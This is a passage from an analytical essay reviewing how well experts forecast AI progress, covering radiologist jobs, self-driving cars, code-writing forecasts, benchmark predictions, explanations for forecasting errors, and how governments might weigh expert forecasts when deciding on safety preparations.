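The job forecast failed much more clearly. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. The Mayo Clinic employs 55% more of them than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. American hospitals offered 1,241 training posts in 2026 and filled 97.6% of them, by the figures in Synthesis Health's *AI Helps Radiology. Does It Help Radiologists?* (2026). (Some evidence against Hinton is beside the point.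 Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, sets his advice against a shortage of about 600 radiologic technologists around San Francisco, but technologists operate the scanners, and Hinton's prediction was about the doctors who read the images.)

AI that reads scans better doesn't eliminate the need for radiologists, partly because they do other work too. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If AI took over all of that, each radiologist could handle about 1.56 times as many cases (1/0.64). Hospitals would still need every radiologist if demand for scans rose by 56%. The number of scans per insured American grew by 60% from 2000 to 2008, after hospitals replaced film with digital images, which were quicker to read.

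The 36% figure is probably too low for this purpose. A reader of the Works in Progress article objected that the figure averages in teaching, hands-on procedures and meals. If a typical diagnostic radiologist spends 60% of the day reading images, fully automating that work would let each one handle 2.5 times as many cases, and demand might not grow as much.

Rules have also protected radiologists' jobs. The public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, and some malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone. The head of New York City's public hospitals has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists", but AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* disputes this. Regulators are moving slowly. In June 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration granted a priority status to software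 that drafts reports on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

Their caution has a precedent in early software for reading mammograms, which did well in trials. By 2010 radiologists used it on about 74% of American mammograms, even though a study of 430,000 screenings from 1998 to 2002 had found that clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. RADAR's result also comes from a reading test, so it doesn't yet show how patients would fare.

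In May 2025 Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He said he was wrong on timing but not on direction, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Hinton admits mistake in predicting AI will replace radiologists* reports. His explanation is fair for his forecast of AI's ability, but it is a poor defence of his advice to stop training radiologists, which only makes sense if hospitals will need fewer of them. Gans and his co-authors avoided this error in *Prediction Machines*. They found Hinton's forecast compelling, but looked up what radiologists do and listed five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term, such as choosing which images to take and overruling the machine.

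### Self-driving cars

Engineers and executives made many dated promises about self-driving cars in the 2010s. These are some of the most specific:

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | Google's sister company Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in suburbs of Phoenix in 2020 |
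| Chris Urmson, head of Google's car project, 2015 | His 11-year-old son will not need a driving licence at 16 | Almost nobody could rely on driverless cars by 2020 |
| Mark Fields, Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride-hailing service in 2021 | Ford shut down the company developing its system in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Driverless cars will provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021 |
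| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla's first paid rides began in one city in 2025, with an employee in the front seat |

Brin was only three years late, because one working service was enough to fulfill his promise. Zimmer's required a national fleet, and at the end of 2024 driverless cars provided only about 0.3% of American ride-hailing trips. The later dates on Brooks's scorecard have been much more accurate.

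Demonstrations of self-driving cars were a poor guide to how soon a service would be ready. A car that makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles will complete a 20-mile demonstration without one about 98% of the time, and its passengers may reasonably think the problem is nearly solved. But American drivers go roughly 500,000 miles between crashes that the police record. To match them, the car must become 500 times more reliable. If its reliability doubles every year, the service will arrive nine years after the demonstration.

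### Amodei's forecast about code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) judged that the 90% forecast had not come true by September 2025. In October 2026 Anthropic reported in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

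Whether Amodei was right depends on whose code we count. For software in general, he was wrong about September 2025, and proving him right at any later date would require counting code from every kind of company. At Anthropic, his 90% forecast came true within eighteen months. It may have come true earlier, because a figure for one month doesn't show when the share first passed 90%. He also made a stricter forecast of "essentially all" code within a year, which was not met even at Anthropic, where the share was described only as over 90% after eighteen months.

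The share of code is also an odd measure of how much work AI has taken over. If engineers write as much code as they always did and Claude adds nine lines for each of theirs, Claude's share is 90% even though nobody has handed over any work. The added code may be very useful, but as with radiologists, a forecast about one task is weak evidence about the whole job, and a 90% share doesn't mean the company could do without 90% of its programmers.

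In October 2026, Todd reviewed 18 months of AI forecasts and found that company leaders were almost the only group that had been too optimistic. He suggests a rule that what they predicted would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Most other forecasters made much larger errors in the opposite direction. The forecast by Anthropic's Amodei fits the rule.

The rule probably makes the leaders look somewhat better than they should. An eighteen-month review can only count a promise that takes three years to come true as still open. AI also progressed unusually fast in that period. Amodei had the further advantage that his company could help make his forecast come true by telling its engineers to use Claude, while the car executives' promises depended on streets and weather as well as software. In 2019 Musk promised a million robotaxis in about a year. They had not appeared six years later,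 which made his promise late by far more than a factor of three.

### Is physical and institutional change always slower?

The late predictions in this history mostly concern physical work, jobs and services. The early arrivals are mostly benchmarks and formal problems, where a computer can check the answer. But there are exceptions on both sides:

| Kind of forecast | Came sooner than predicted | Came later than predicted, or not yet |
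|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks and formal problems | MATH; olympiad gold; a Millennium Prize Problem | A computer chess champion; the SWE-bench score for 2025 |
| Physical work | Brooks's San Francisco taxis, if remote help is allowed | Million-car robotaxi fleets; folding laundry |
| Jobs, sales and services | AI companies' revenue | Fewer radiologists; mostly driverless Lyft rides |

Chess fits the pattern least well. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, but it took forty. Chess is as formal as any problem in mathematics, so checkable answers alone were not enough for fast progress. Researchers also needed methods that could learn from those answers and enough computing power to run them. The pattern therefore describes the years since 2012 much better than the field's whole history.

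Revenue is the main exception among measures of deployment, because it grew faster than predicted. Todd notes that *AI 2027*, which many readers thought extreme, predicted that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion, roughly 70% more. Customers can start using a chatbot or coding tool the same day, without buying a machine or asking a regulator. Machines also make 94% of the moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram, according to Works in Progress. Nobody needs a licence to remove a post, and a mistake is usually easy to reverse. Adoption seems to be slow mainly where an error can injure someone or where the law requires a person to sign off.

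Regulators and other institutions don't explain all of the delay in radiology either. Reading a scan is a digital task with a checkable answer, but AI's ability to do it still lagged behind predictions, and GPT-5 got 70% of the hard cases wrong.

The pattern may also arise because different people made the two kinds of forecast. Many of the predictions that came true late or not at all came from executives with something to sell, or from people like Hinton who were talking about someone else's profession. The forecasts that AI beat came largely from specialists and cautious generalists. A fair test would require the same people to make both kinds of forecast.

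In 2016 Hinton made a prediction about radiology that proved too early, yet by his own later account he still thought machines smarter than people were decades away. The AI researchers surveyed that year predicted several kinds of milestones. Alexander found that by 2023 AI had begun writing high-school essays but still could not fold laundry or match the best players of the video game Angry Birds. Of those two failures, only the laundry one fits the pattern. Most of the forecasters in Todd's review expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred, but they were right to expect no large effect on the wider economy by now. This supports the first half of the pattern, but it suggests that predictions about jobs and services were too early largely because of who made them.

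## Explanations of the errors, tested against the record

Forecasters and their critics have offered several explanations for why most forecasts since 2020 predicted slower progress than occurred. Each explanation implies a different pattern of errors, so we can check it against the recorded ones.

### Curves read as straight lines

Todd blames some of his errors on misreading benchmark scores. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, rather than one from 10% to 12%. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve because a typical benchmark has a few easy problems, many of middling difficulty and a few very hard ones. A model that improves steadily will gain few points at first, then many, then few again.

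Log-odds turn this kind of curve into a straight line. If a model solves a fraction *p* of the problems, then

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

This is 0 at a score of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. Suppose a benchmark stands at 2% and gains 1.3 in log-odds every half-year, so that the odds of solving a problem multiply by about 3.7 each time:

| | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
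|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −3.9 | −2.6 | −1.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Score | 2% | 7% | 22% | 50% | 79% |
| Straight line through the first two scores | 2% | 7% | 12% | 17% | 22% |

After two years the straight line is 57 points too low.

Thinking in log-odds would not have helped much with the ARC puzzles, though they look like a good example of this mistake. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), four years of scores at or below 5% led many people to expect to wait years more, until o3 scored 75.7% in December 2024. GPT-3's score of 0% has no log-odds, so the early results give no slope to extend. The rise from 5% to 75.7% was also a gain of 4.1 in log-odds within a single year, while the benchmark in the table would need more than a year and a half to gain that much.

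The groups of forecasters with the best-known misses did not extrapolate in a straight line either. In 2021 Hypermind's forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 7% to 12.7% by June 2022 and to just over 50% by 2025, when a straight line through the first two figures would reach only about 30%. Their forecast rose by a sensible and steady amount, roughly 0.7 in log-odds a year, but the actual gain in the first year was 2.6. LEAP's experts forecast slower growth than a straight line would have given. The best FrontierMath score was 19% when they made their forecasts in summer 2025, and they expected 31% by the end of the year. Gaining another 12 points every half-year would have brought the score to 79% by the end of 2027, but their median forecast was 55%.

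Misreading the curve may well explain Todd's errors, but these crowds mainly misjudged the speed of progress. Expecting an S-curve also misled some of the people whose forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Log-odds forecasts assume that a score can reach 100%, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* puts the share of faulty questions in that benchmark at 5 to 10%. Those questions lower the maximum achievable score, though not as far as the 81% where scores stopped.

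### Halfway between two trends

In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, but it did. Todd says his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, and that he gave too little weight to the chance of further acceleration.

A time horizon of one hour would grow to 8 hours in 21 months if it doubled every seven months, and to about 38 hours if it doubled every four. A forecaster who thinks the two trends equally likely might predict the average, 23 hours. That is a reasonable single figure, although it will be off by 15 hours whichever trend holds. People who forecast this way should make moderate errors, underestimating progress if the new trend holds and overestimating it otherwise, and their errors should shrink as the trend becomes clear.

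Todd's record fits this explanation, since he reports correcting both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecasting more accurately afterwards. Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon in January 2026 fits too, since it lay between the old trend's 20 hours and the 30 or more that the recent pace implied. LEAP's experts don't fit, because they expected time horizons to grow much more slowly after 2026 than either trend implied.

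There were also good arguments for expecting progress to slow. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, the podcast host Wiblin (2026) explains that more than two-thirds of the reasoning models' improvement seems to have come from letting them think for longer. Companies could increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but the world does not have enough chips to go from one minute to a hundred in ordinary use. Wiblin was not confident in this argument when he gave it in January 2026. AI companies had run into diminishing returns several times before, and each time had found something else to scale up.

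### The missing ingredient

Bengio, Hofstadter and Litt all traced their surprise to a belief that AI lacked something essential. Todd had also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. If such beliefs were the main cause of error, forecasts should be worst where the supposedly missing ability matters most, and people should change their minds abruptly when a model succeeds without it. Both are true of research mathematics, where the field's median forecast for a famous result was 28 years too late. Bengio also changed his mind abruptly, taking months to reverse a position he had argued for years.

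Sceptics could be right that models lacked something important and still overestimate how long progress would take. In early 2025 many people in the industry hoped that training models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, would make them better at everything else. Wiblin reports that this mostly didn't happen. The models became much better at mathematics but could not reliably book a flight, and a senior employee at an AI company told him that he had lengthened his own timeline as a result. By January 2026 Anthropic's models were getting better at working independently, which Wiblin attributed to training them directly on that kind of task. The company had made progress without the generalisation people had hoped for.

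Researchers sometimes improve a model's reasoning by accident. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt examines the 18-point rise in the best MATH score between 2022 and 2023. The team behind the record had trained GPT-4 to put each step of a solution on a new line, purely so that a program could tell the steps apart. Steinhardt suspects that this also made the model reason better and added about 8 points. He had listed better step-by-step reasoning as a likely source of gains, but he had expected it to come from cleverer ways to prompt a finished model.

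A theory about what AI lacks can't explain every wrong prediction. It gives no reason to underestimate AI companies' revenue, for example, and most superforecasters probably had no such theory when they underestimated how well AI would do on exam-style benchmarks.

### Growth in money and computing power

Forecasters did worst on the quantities most directly tied to investment, as we would expect if they had neglected it. XPT's participants predicted that the most expensive training run by 2030 would cost under $200 million. The 2025 survey's median forecast for AI revenue was about half the true figure. Epoch AI read the 33 explanations that entrants gave for their revenue forecasts and found that many had extrapolated growth of two to three times a year, which was much too slow.

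Failing to account for investment explains much less of the error on benchmarks. Steinhardt estimated that the extra training data he had forgotten to allow for accounted for only about 2 of the 18 points gained on MATH. Forecasters also have to estimate what the spending will achieve. Cotra's 2020 model already assumed rapid growth in spending, but its median date for transformative AI was still about 2050, because the date depended heavily on how much computation such a system would need.

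Spending cannot keep growing at this rate either. Wiblin points out that the AI industry has expanded partly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from other uses, and that by 2032 there would be little left to take. Anyone who has learned from the past few years to extend the spending trend could then make the opposite error and overestimate growth.

### Fear of seeming credulous

Researchers who predict fast progress risk looking gullible. When Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, many people accused him of believing AI executives' hype. He now thinks he underestimated the pace. Executives have the opposite incentive, because bold forecasts attract investors. If fear of embarrassment holds researchers back, their private or anonymous forecasts should be bolder than their public ones.

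Hofstadter voiced his fears about AI in private for years while his articles stayed dismissive. Steinhardt's colleagues also seemed more cautious in conversation than the AI experts were in XPT, but he attributes the difference to effort and selection, neither of which has to do with embarrassment. The selection explanation is that experts who bother to register a forecast may be better at forecasting.

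But social pressure probably affected what some researchers were willing to say much more than what they believed. AI Impacts does not publish its respondents' names, so they had no reason to fear ridicule, yet they still predicted that AI would not produce a famous mathematical result until the 2050s. Hypermind paid its forecasters only for accuracy. Public statements about human-level AI also give dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, whereas embarrassment would make the public dates later.

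### How experts defend failed forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from political and economic experts for almost 20 years and published the results in 2005. Each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government's position getting stronger, getting weaker or staying the same. Collins reports in *Expert Political Judgment* that the experts barely did better than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance. Tetlock also catalogued how they defended their failed predictions, and there are examples of each main type of defence in AI forecasting.

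Epoch AI offered the "I was almost right" defence on Christiano's behalf after the olympiad, pointing out that one harder problem among the first five could have won him the bet. Christiano himself simply conceded. Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that Tetlock's experts often claimed near misses of their own, but almost none made the same allowance for rivals whose predictions failed. Anyone who excuses Christiano because the exam was easy should have been equally ready to excuse Yudkowsky if a harder exam had kept AI just short of gold.

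In 2025, Hinton admitted that he had been wrong about radiologists and said that only the timing was off. But a capability forecast is mostly a claim about timing. Few people in 2016 doubted that software would eventually read scans well.

"The conditions were not met" means that the forecast rested on a false premise. Lifland and Kokotajlo used this defence when they graded *AI 2027*, blaming the shortfall in AI's contribution to research mainly on a starting estimate that was too high. Their explanation was reasonable and open, but it replaced one uncertain estimate with another, and the group reversed its verdict in November 2026.

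Some of Tetlock's experts also said that they had "made the right mistake", arguing that it is better to be safe than sorry. When he adjusted the scores to allow for this, the least accurate group still scored lower than the others.

These defences matter because people who use them have less reason to revise. Tetlock calculated how far each surprised expert should have moved, given the odds the expert had stated beforehand. "Foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories, moved 59% of that distance. "Hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, moved 19%, and in some exercises they moved the wrong way. By Christiano's yardstick, an olympiad gold should have raised his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. A typical fox would have stopped near 34% and a typical hedgehog near 28%. We can't tell how far the olympiad alone moved Christiano, because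 so much else had happened by the time of his later forecasts.

Defending a forecast can explain why someone stays wrong, but not the original error. The belief that AI lacks some ingredient fits the largest misses, and neglect of investment fits the repeated misses on revenue. In many of the crowd forecasts, people also expected a fast trend to slow down soon, as LEAP's experts did for both FrontierMath and time horizons. Forecasters might expect a slowdown because they think AI lacks an ingredient, chips will run short or trends usually revert, and a median forecast doesn't show which of these reasons they had.

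### A regression test for under-reaction

Most of these habits would leave the same trace in the data: the average forecast would move in the right direction but not far enough. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, devised a test for this in economic forecasts. It needs two successive forecasts of the same outcome, and then the outcome itself:

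outcome − new forecast = *c* + *β* × (new forecast − old forecast) + noise

The left side is the error that remains after a revision, and the bracket on the right is the revision. If the average moves as far as the evidence warrants, the revision does not predict the remaining error, so the slope *β* is zero.

Suppose a panel expects a benchmark score of 20%, and then a new result justifies 40%. If only half the panel updates, the average forecast rises to 30%. The revision is 10 points, and the score will on average be 10 points above the new forecast, so the slope is 1. More generally, if a share *λ* of the panel fails to update, the average moves 1 − *λ* of the distance, leaving *λ*. The slope is therefore *λ*/(1 − *λ*), which is positive whenever anyone fails to update. A negative slope means the average moved too far.

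Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a slope of 1.23 for American inflation forecasts from 1969 to 2010. That implies a *λ* of about 0.55, as if professional forecasters took in new information only every six or seven months.

A positive slope can arise even when every forecaster reasons well. Suppose that everyone updates at once, but each person sees only a noisy part of the evidence and rightly discounts it. Averaging the forecasts cancels the noise but leaves the discounts, so the average moves too little. Concern for reputation can have the same effect. If clients dislike revisions, so a forecaster minimises her expected squared error plus *α* times the square of her revision, the slope equals *α*. The test therefore cannot separate slow learning from the social pressures discussed above. Coibion and Gorodnichenko doubt that reputation was the main cause in inflation forecasts, since they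 found similar results for consumers and financial markets.

They also found that forecasters showed little of this sluggishness after the attacks of 11 September 2001, a highly visible event. If AI forecasters behave the same way, they should under-react least after events like ChatGPT's release and most during quiet periods. The slope may also change for other reasons. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?* argues that forecasters' systematic errors change over time, in which case a single slope for four decades may not describe any particular year well.

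Very little AI data meets the test's requirements. XPT had two rounds of forecasts, but only a few of its 38 resolved questions concern AI. The 2025 survey's successor, AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, covers a new year, so it provides no second forecast of the same outcome. LEAP's first repeated question is about 2040. The most promising source is Metaculus, which stores forecasts as they change. According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI progress tournament*, 69 of the 111 AI questions that Open Philanthropy commissioned there in 2019 had clear answers by June 2023.

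Four cases already described in this history give at least the direction of the revision and of the error that remained:

| Forecast | Revision | Error that remained | Sign of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score in 2024, XPT superforecasters | Up, after Minerva | Too low | Positive |
| FrontierMath at the end of 2025, AI Digest entrants | From 30% below the result to 10% above it, after o3 | Too high | Negative |
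| Most expensive training run by 2030, XPT experts | Down, after discussion | Almost certainly far too low | Negative |
| Famous mathematical problem solved, AI Impacts | From 2050 to about 2054 | 28 years too late | Negative |

Only the first case looks like under-reaction. The FrontierMath entrants over-reacted, and in the last two cases the average moved away from the truth, which slow learning can't explain. Four cases are far too few to estimate a slope, especially since they use different units and two of them have different people before and after. Coibion and Gorodnichenko had about 165 quarters of data, and their slope had a standard error of 0.50. With 40 equally noisy AI questions, the standard error would be about 1, too large to distinguish a slope of 1.23 from zero. AI questions also tend to be correlated, so 40 of them would contain less information than 40 independent ones.

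### Poor forecasts or an unlikely outcome?

Perhaps the forecasts were reasonable and AI happened to progress unusually fast. Some evidence supports this. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI progress tournament* cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. So at least one group of forecasters did not habitually underestimate progress before the surprises of 2022.

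Revisions since then have also gone in both directions, which they wouldn't if people were steadily catching up. Wiblin reports that Metaculus's date for strong AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025. Up to a year of that shift could be due to the passage of time, but the rest reflects a real change of opinion. Much of the field then moved back towards earlier dates in 2026.

We can estimate how much luck would be needed. Three of the large misses cover separate periods, so each group could have learned from the one before. Hypermind's forecasters gave at most about 5% to anything like the MATH score of June 2022. The XPT experts gave an average of 25% to four results between 2022 and 2025. LEAP's experts gave no more than 25% to a FrontierMath score as high as the one that AI reached by September 2026. If all three groups were well calibrated, the chance of three such outcomes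 in a row was

0.05 × 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.3%

But these forecasts are famous because they were wrong. Suppose each period had five unrelated forecasts of the same kind, and people remember only the worst. The chance that at least one of the five goes this badly is 23% in the first period and 76% in each of the others, so the chance of a memorable miss in all three is about 13%. Benchmark scores are closely related, so the effective number of forecasts was smaller than five, and the true figure is between 0.3% and 13%. Luck probably explains some of the record, but not all of it.

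If luck was the main cause, forecasts made once the fast trend was known should be too high about as often as too low. Instead, time horizons had almost reached LEAP's forecast for December 2026 by May, revenue had passed the year-end forecast by July, and in November the AI Futures Project accepted an acceleration to which its own model had given a very low probability in August.

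## How much weight expert forecasts deserve in AI strategy

Governments and companies have to make decisions about AI before anyone knows which forecasts were right. They have several ways to choose which forecasters to believe, and there is a serious argument for each.

### Whom to believe

Deferring to the majority of experts is the easiest policy to defend, because an outsider usually can't judge a dissenter's technical arguments. Averaging many forecasts also cancels the errors that differ from person to person, but not the errors that people share. Suppose each of a thousand researchers' forecasts is typically off by ten years. If their errors are independent, the average will typically be off by about four months. If any two researchers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will typically be off by about seven years, and asking another thousand people will hardly help. AI researchers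 read the same papers and react to the same events, so their errors are probably far from independent. There is also no single majority view to defer to, because the wording of a survey question can move the forecast date by decades.

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament which showed that scoring people over many questions can identify those who consistently beat the rest. AI has supplied far fewer independent questions, so luck can explain more of a good recent record. If 32 people answer five yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, on average one will get all five right. Careful modelling and frequent updates also don't guarantee that a forecast will hold. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project wrote that their dates had barely changed and that they felt "somewhat more confident", but they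 made their largest revision less than three months later.

Company insiders are the experts most likely to know something that others don't, because they use new models months before the public does. But they also profit from excitement about AI, and company leaders' recent forecasts have tended to be too optimistic. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which the research organisation RAND published in April 2026, points out that the companies investing most in AI often make the boldest predictions. Their spending therefore doesn't independently confirm their forecasts. A company may also spend heavily because it fears what would happen if a rival succeeded first.

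Even honest insiders can misjudge their own experience. In a 2025 trial that the RAND review describes, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. In May 2026, METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and concluded that the company's staff survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions, and noted earlier research showing how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Insiders' measurements, especially those an outsider has checked, therefore deserve more weight than their impressions.

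Another option is to discount all the dates and plan for a wide range of futures. The RAND review rates predictions of a specific date lowest for robustness, and gives high ratings to trends in computing power, investment and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should the crucial events take longer.

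This is good advice, but it doesn't remove the need for probabilities. A government with a limited budget must spend more preparing for some futures than for others, and its choices imply some view of how likely each one is. Others can check that view only if the government states it.

### Two conditions for trusting an expert

The conditions in which experts learned their judgment are a better guide to which forecasts to trust than their reputations. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust only if the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the expert has had enough opportunity to learn them. They had expected to disagree, since Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments go wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions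 without comparing options. Learning the cues takes feedback, which Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say must be immediate and accurate.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could detect dangerous infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. Infections produce recurring signs, and a nurse soon learns whether she was right. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because a share's price would already reflect any public information that could predict it.

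Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores partly meet the conditions. Time horizons have doubled at a fairly steady rate for years, and forecasters learn how they did within twelve months. Some have improved as a result, including Todd, who had corrected two of his habits by the end of 2025. But the regularities don't last. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, and a new method, such as the long reasoning that o1 introduced, can change the pace of progress across the board. A forecaster may get feedback on a test only two or three times before somebody replaces it.

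Forecasts that put human-level AI a decade or more away fail both conditions. A forecaster will see only three or four successive ten-year forecasts resolve in a career, and human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once. The date also depends on elections, wars, chip supplies and methods nobody has invented yet. Kahneman and Klein consider long-range political forecasting impossible, and ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

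Technology may be easier to forecast than politics, since computing became steadily cheaper through decades of political upheaval. But a forecaster who knows how much computing power will exist in 2036 still has to judge what AI will do with it, and she has had no practice at that. An explicit model, such as Cotra's or the AI Futures Project's, replaces only some of her intuition, because she still has to choose the inputs.

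Experts can't easily tell where their skill ends. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some parts of their work and poor at others, which they think is the norm. Auditors, for example, may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. An AI researcher may likewise be excellent at predicting whether a training method will work but poor at predicting when AI will replace researchers. She may feel equally sure of both predictions, because confidence often depends on how consistent the evidence is, even if it is weak.

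Experience can even teach forecasters the wrong lesson when their predictions help cause the outcome. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician known for sensing which patients would soon develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, and since he didn't wash his hands between patients, he gave them the disease. Technology forecasts can also affect what happens. Gordon Moore said that his law about the growth of chips had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind unless it kept to the curve. If an AI executive predicts rapid progress, uses that prediction to raise money and then achieves the progress, his success is better evidence that he can run a company than that he can forecast things he doesn't control.

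### Why the early tail matters more than the median

A policymaker may not need to settle which experts are right. Suppose a government is considering a safety programme. Preparing costs 1 unit, and being unprepared when a dangerous capability arrives costs 20. If preparation prevents the whole loss, and *p* is the chance that the capability arrives during the period the programme covers, the government should prepare when

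20 × *p* > 1, so *p* > 5%

This calculation doesn't use the median date. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the pooled forecast gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by 2047 but a 10% chance by 2027. A minister who heard only the 2047 date might have put the programme off for a decade, but would have started at once on hearing the 10% figure from the same forecast.

Now suppose that a panel of generalists gives the capability a 3% chance and a group of company insiders gives it 20%. A government that puts weight *w* on the insiders and the rest on the panel has an overall probability of

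0.03 × (1 − *w*) + 0.20 × *w*

This exceeds 5% when *w* is more than 0.02/0.17, or about 12%. Even if the government thinks the insiders are biased and gives the panel seven times as much weight, it can still conclude that it should prepare.

The answer changes quickly as preparation becomes more expensive:

| Cost of preparing | Prepare if the chance exceeds | Weight the insiders need |
|---|---|---|
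| 1 | 5% | 12% |
| 2 | 10% | 41% |
| 3 | 15% | 71% |
| 4 | 20% | 100%, and then only to break even |

If preparation costs 4, the government shouldn't prepare even when it trusts the insiders almost completely. Whom it believes hardly affects the decision in the cheapest and most expensive cases. It matters most in between, so it makes sense to estimate the costs before arguing about the experts.

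However, the costs are at least as uncertain as the probabilities. If the loss from being unprepared is 200 instead of 20, the threshold for the most expensive programme falls from 20% to 2%, and even the panel's forecast is high enough to justify it. The RAND review warns that anyone who points to a large enough catastrophe can justify almost any level of precaution this way. It also argues that people tend to underestimate the downsides of preparing. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over small ones or hold back defensive uses of AI, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued. Preparation may also fail, and if it would prevent only half the loss, the threshold doubles.

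A government can often do something cheaper first. Say the chance is 10%, full preparation costs 4, and monitoring costs 0.5. If the capability is coming, monitoring has an 80% chance of giving enough warning to prepare in time. Ignoring false alarms, the expected costs are:

- Prepare now: 4
- Do nothing: 0.10 × 20 = 2
- Monitor, and prepare on a warning: 0.5 + 0.10 × (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 20) = 1.22

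Monitoring is the best choice here only because the warning is reliable. If the warning came early enough in fewer than about 31% of cases, doing nothing would be better. Some preparations also take so long that no realistic warning would be early enough. According to the RAND review, retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance need years of legislative and administrative work, so governments must begin that work before AI displaces anyone.

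### Fermi and Szilard

Bengio credits the researcher Allan Dafoe with the point that caution means different things in science and in decision-making. He quotes the physicist Leo Szilard's account of a 1939 disagreement with Enrico Fermi over how to respond to a possible nuclear chain reaction, to which Fermi gave a 10% chance. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take every necessary precaution.

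A cautious scientist waits for strong evidence before announcing a result so that people don't believe something false, while a cautious decision-maker compares how much harm each mistake would do. Fermi and Szilard could therefore have agreed on the 10% and still wanted different things done. On the figures above, the threshold for a programme that costs 1 is 5%, so Szilard would have been right to prepare. The threshold for a programme that costs 4 is 20%, so Szilard's rule of assuming that the event will happen is too strong to apply everywhere.

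An expert can mislead decision-makers by applying scientific caution to a forecast. Suppose she believes that a dangerous capability has an 8% chance of arriving by 2030 but tells a parliamentary committee 3%, because she has no proof and doesn't want to seem alarmist. The committee's threshold for acting is 5%, so it does nothing. She has in effect made the committee's decision without knowing the consequences. An expert who exaggerates to prompt action makes the same mistake in the other direction. Both should report the probability they believe and let the committee decide how careful to be.

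### Trends, panels and inspections

Governments can also rely less on experts' judgment. The simplest substitute is to extend a trend, which did better than individual forecasters in XPT. Kahneman and Klein describe an older result that helps to explain why. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to diagnose 861 patients from personality tests, then built a formula for each clinician that imitated their judgments. Unlike the clinicians, the formulas gave the same answer to the same evidence every time, and they were nearly always more accurate on new cases.

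Forecasters who extend a trend still have to choose which stretch of data to use. The RAND review notes that AI systems would handle week-long projects by the late 2020s if time horizons followed their long-run trend, but possibly as early as late 2026 if the recent acceleration continued. The measurements are also becoming less reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as well as improving rapidly.

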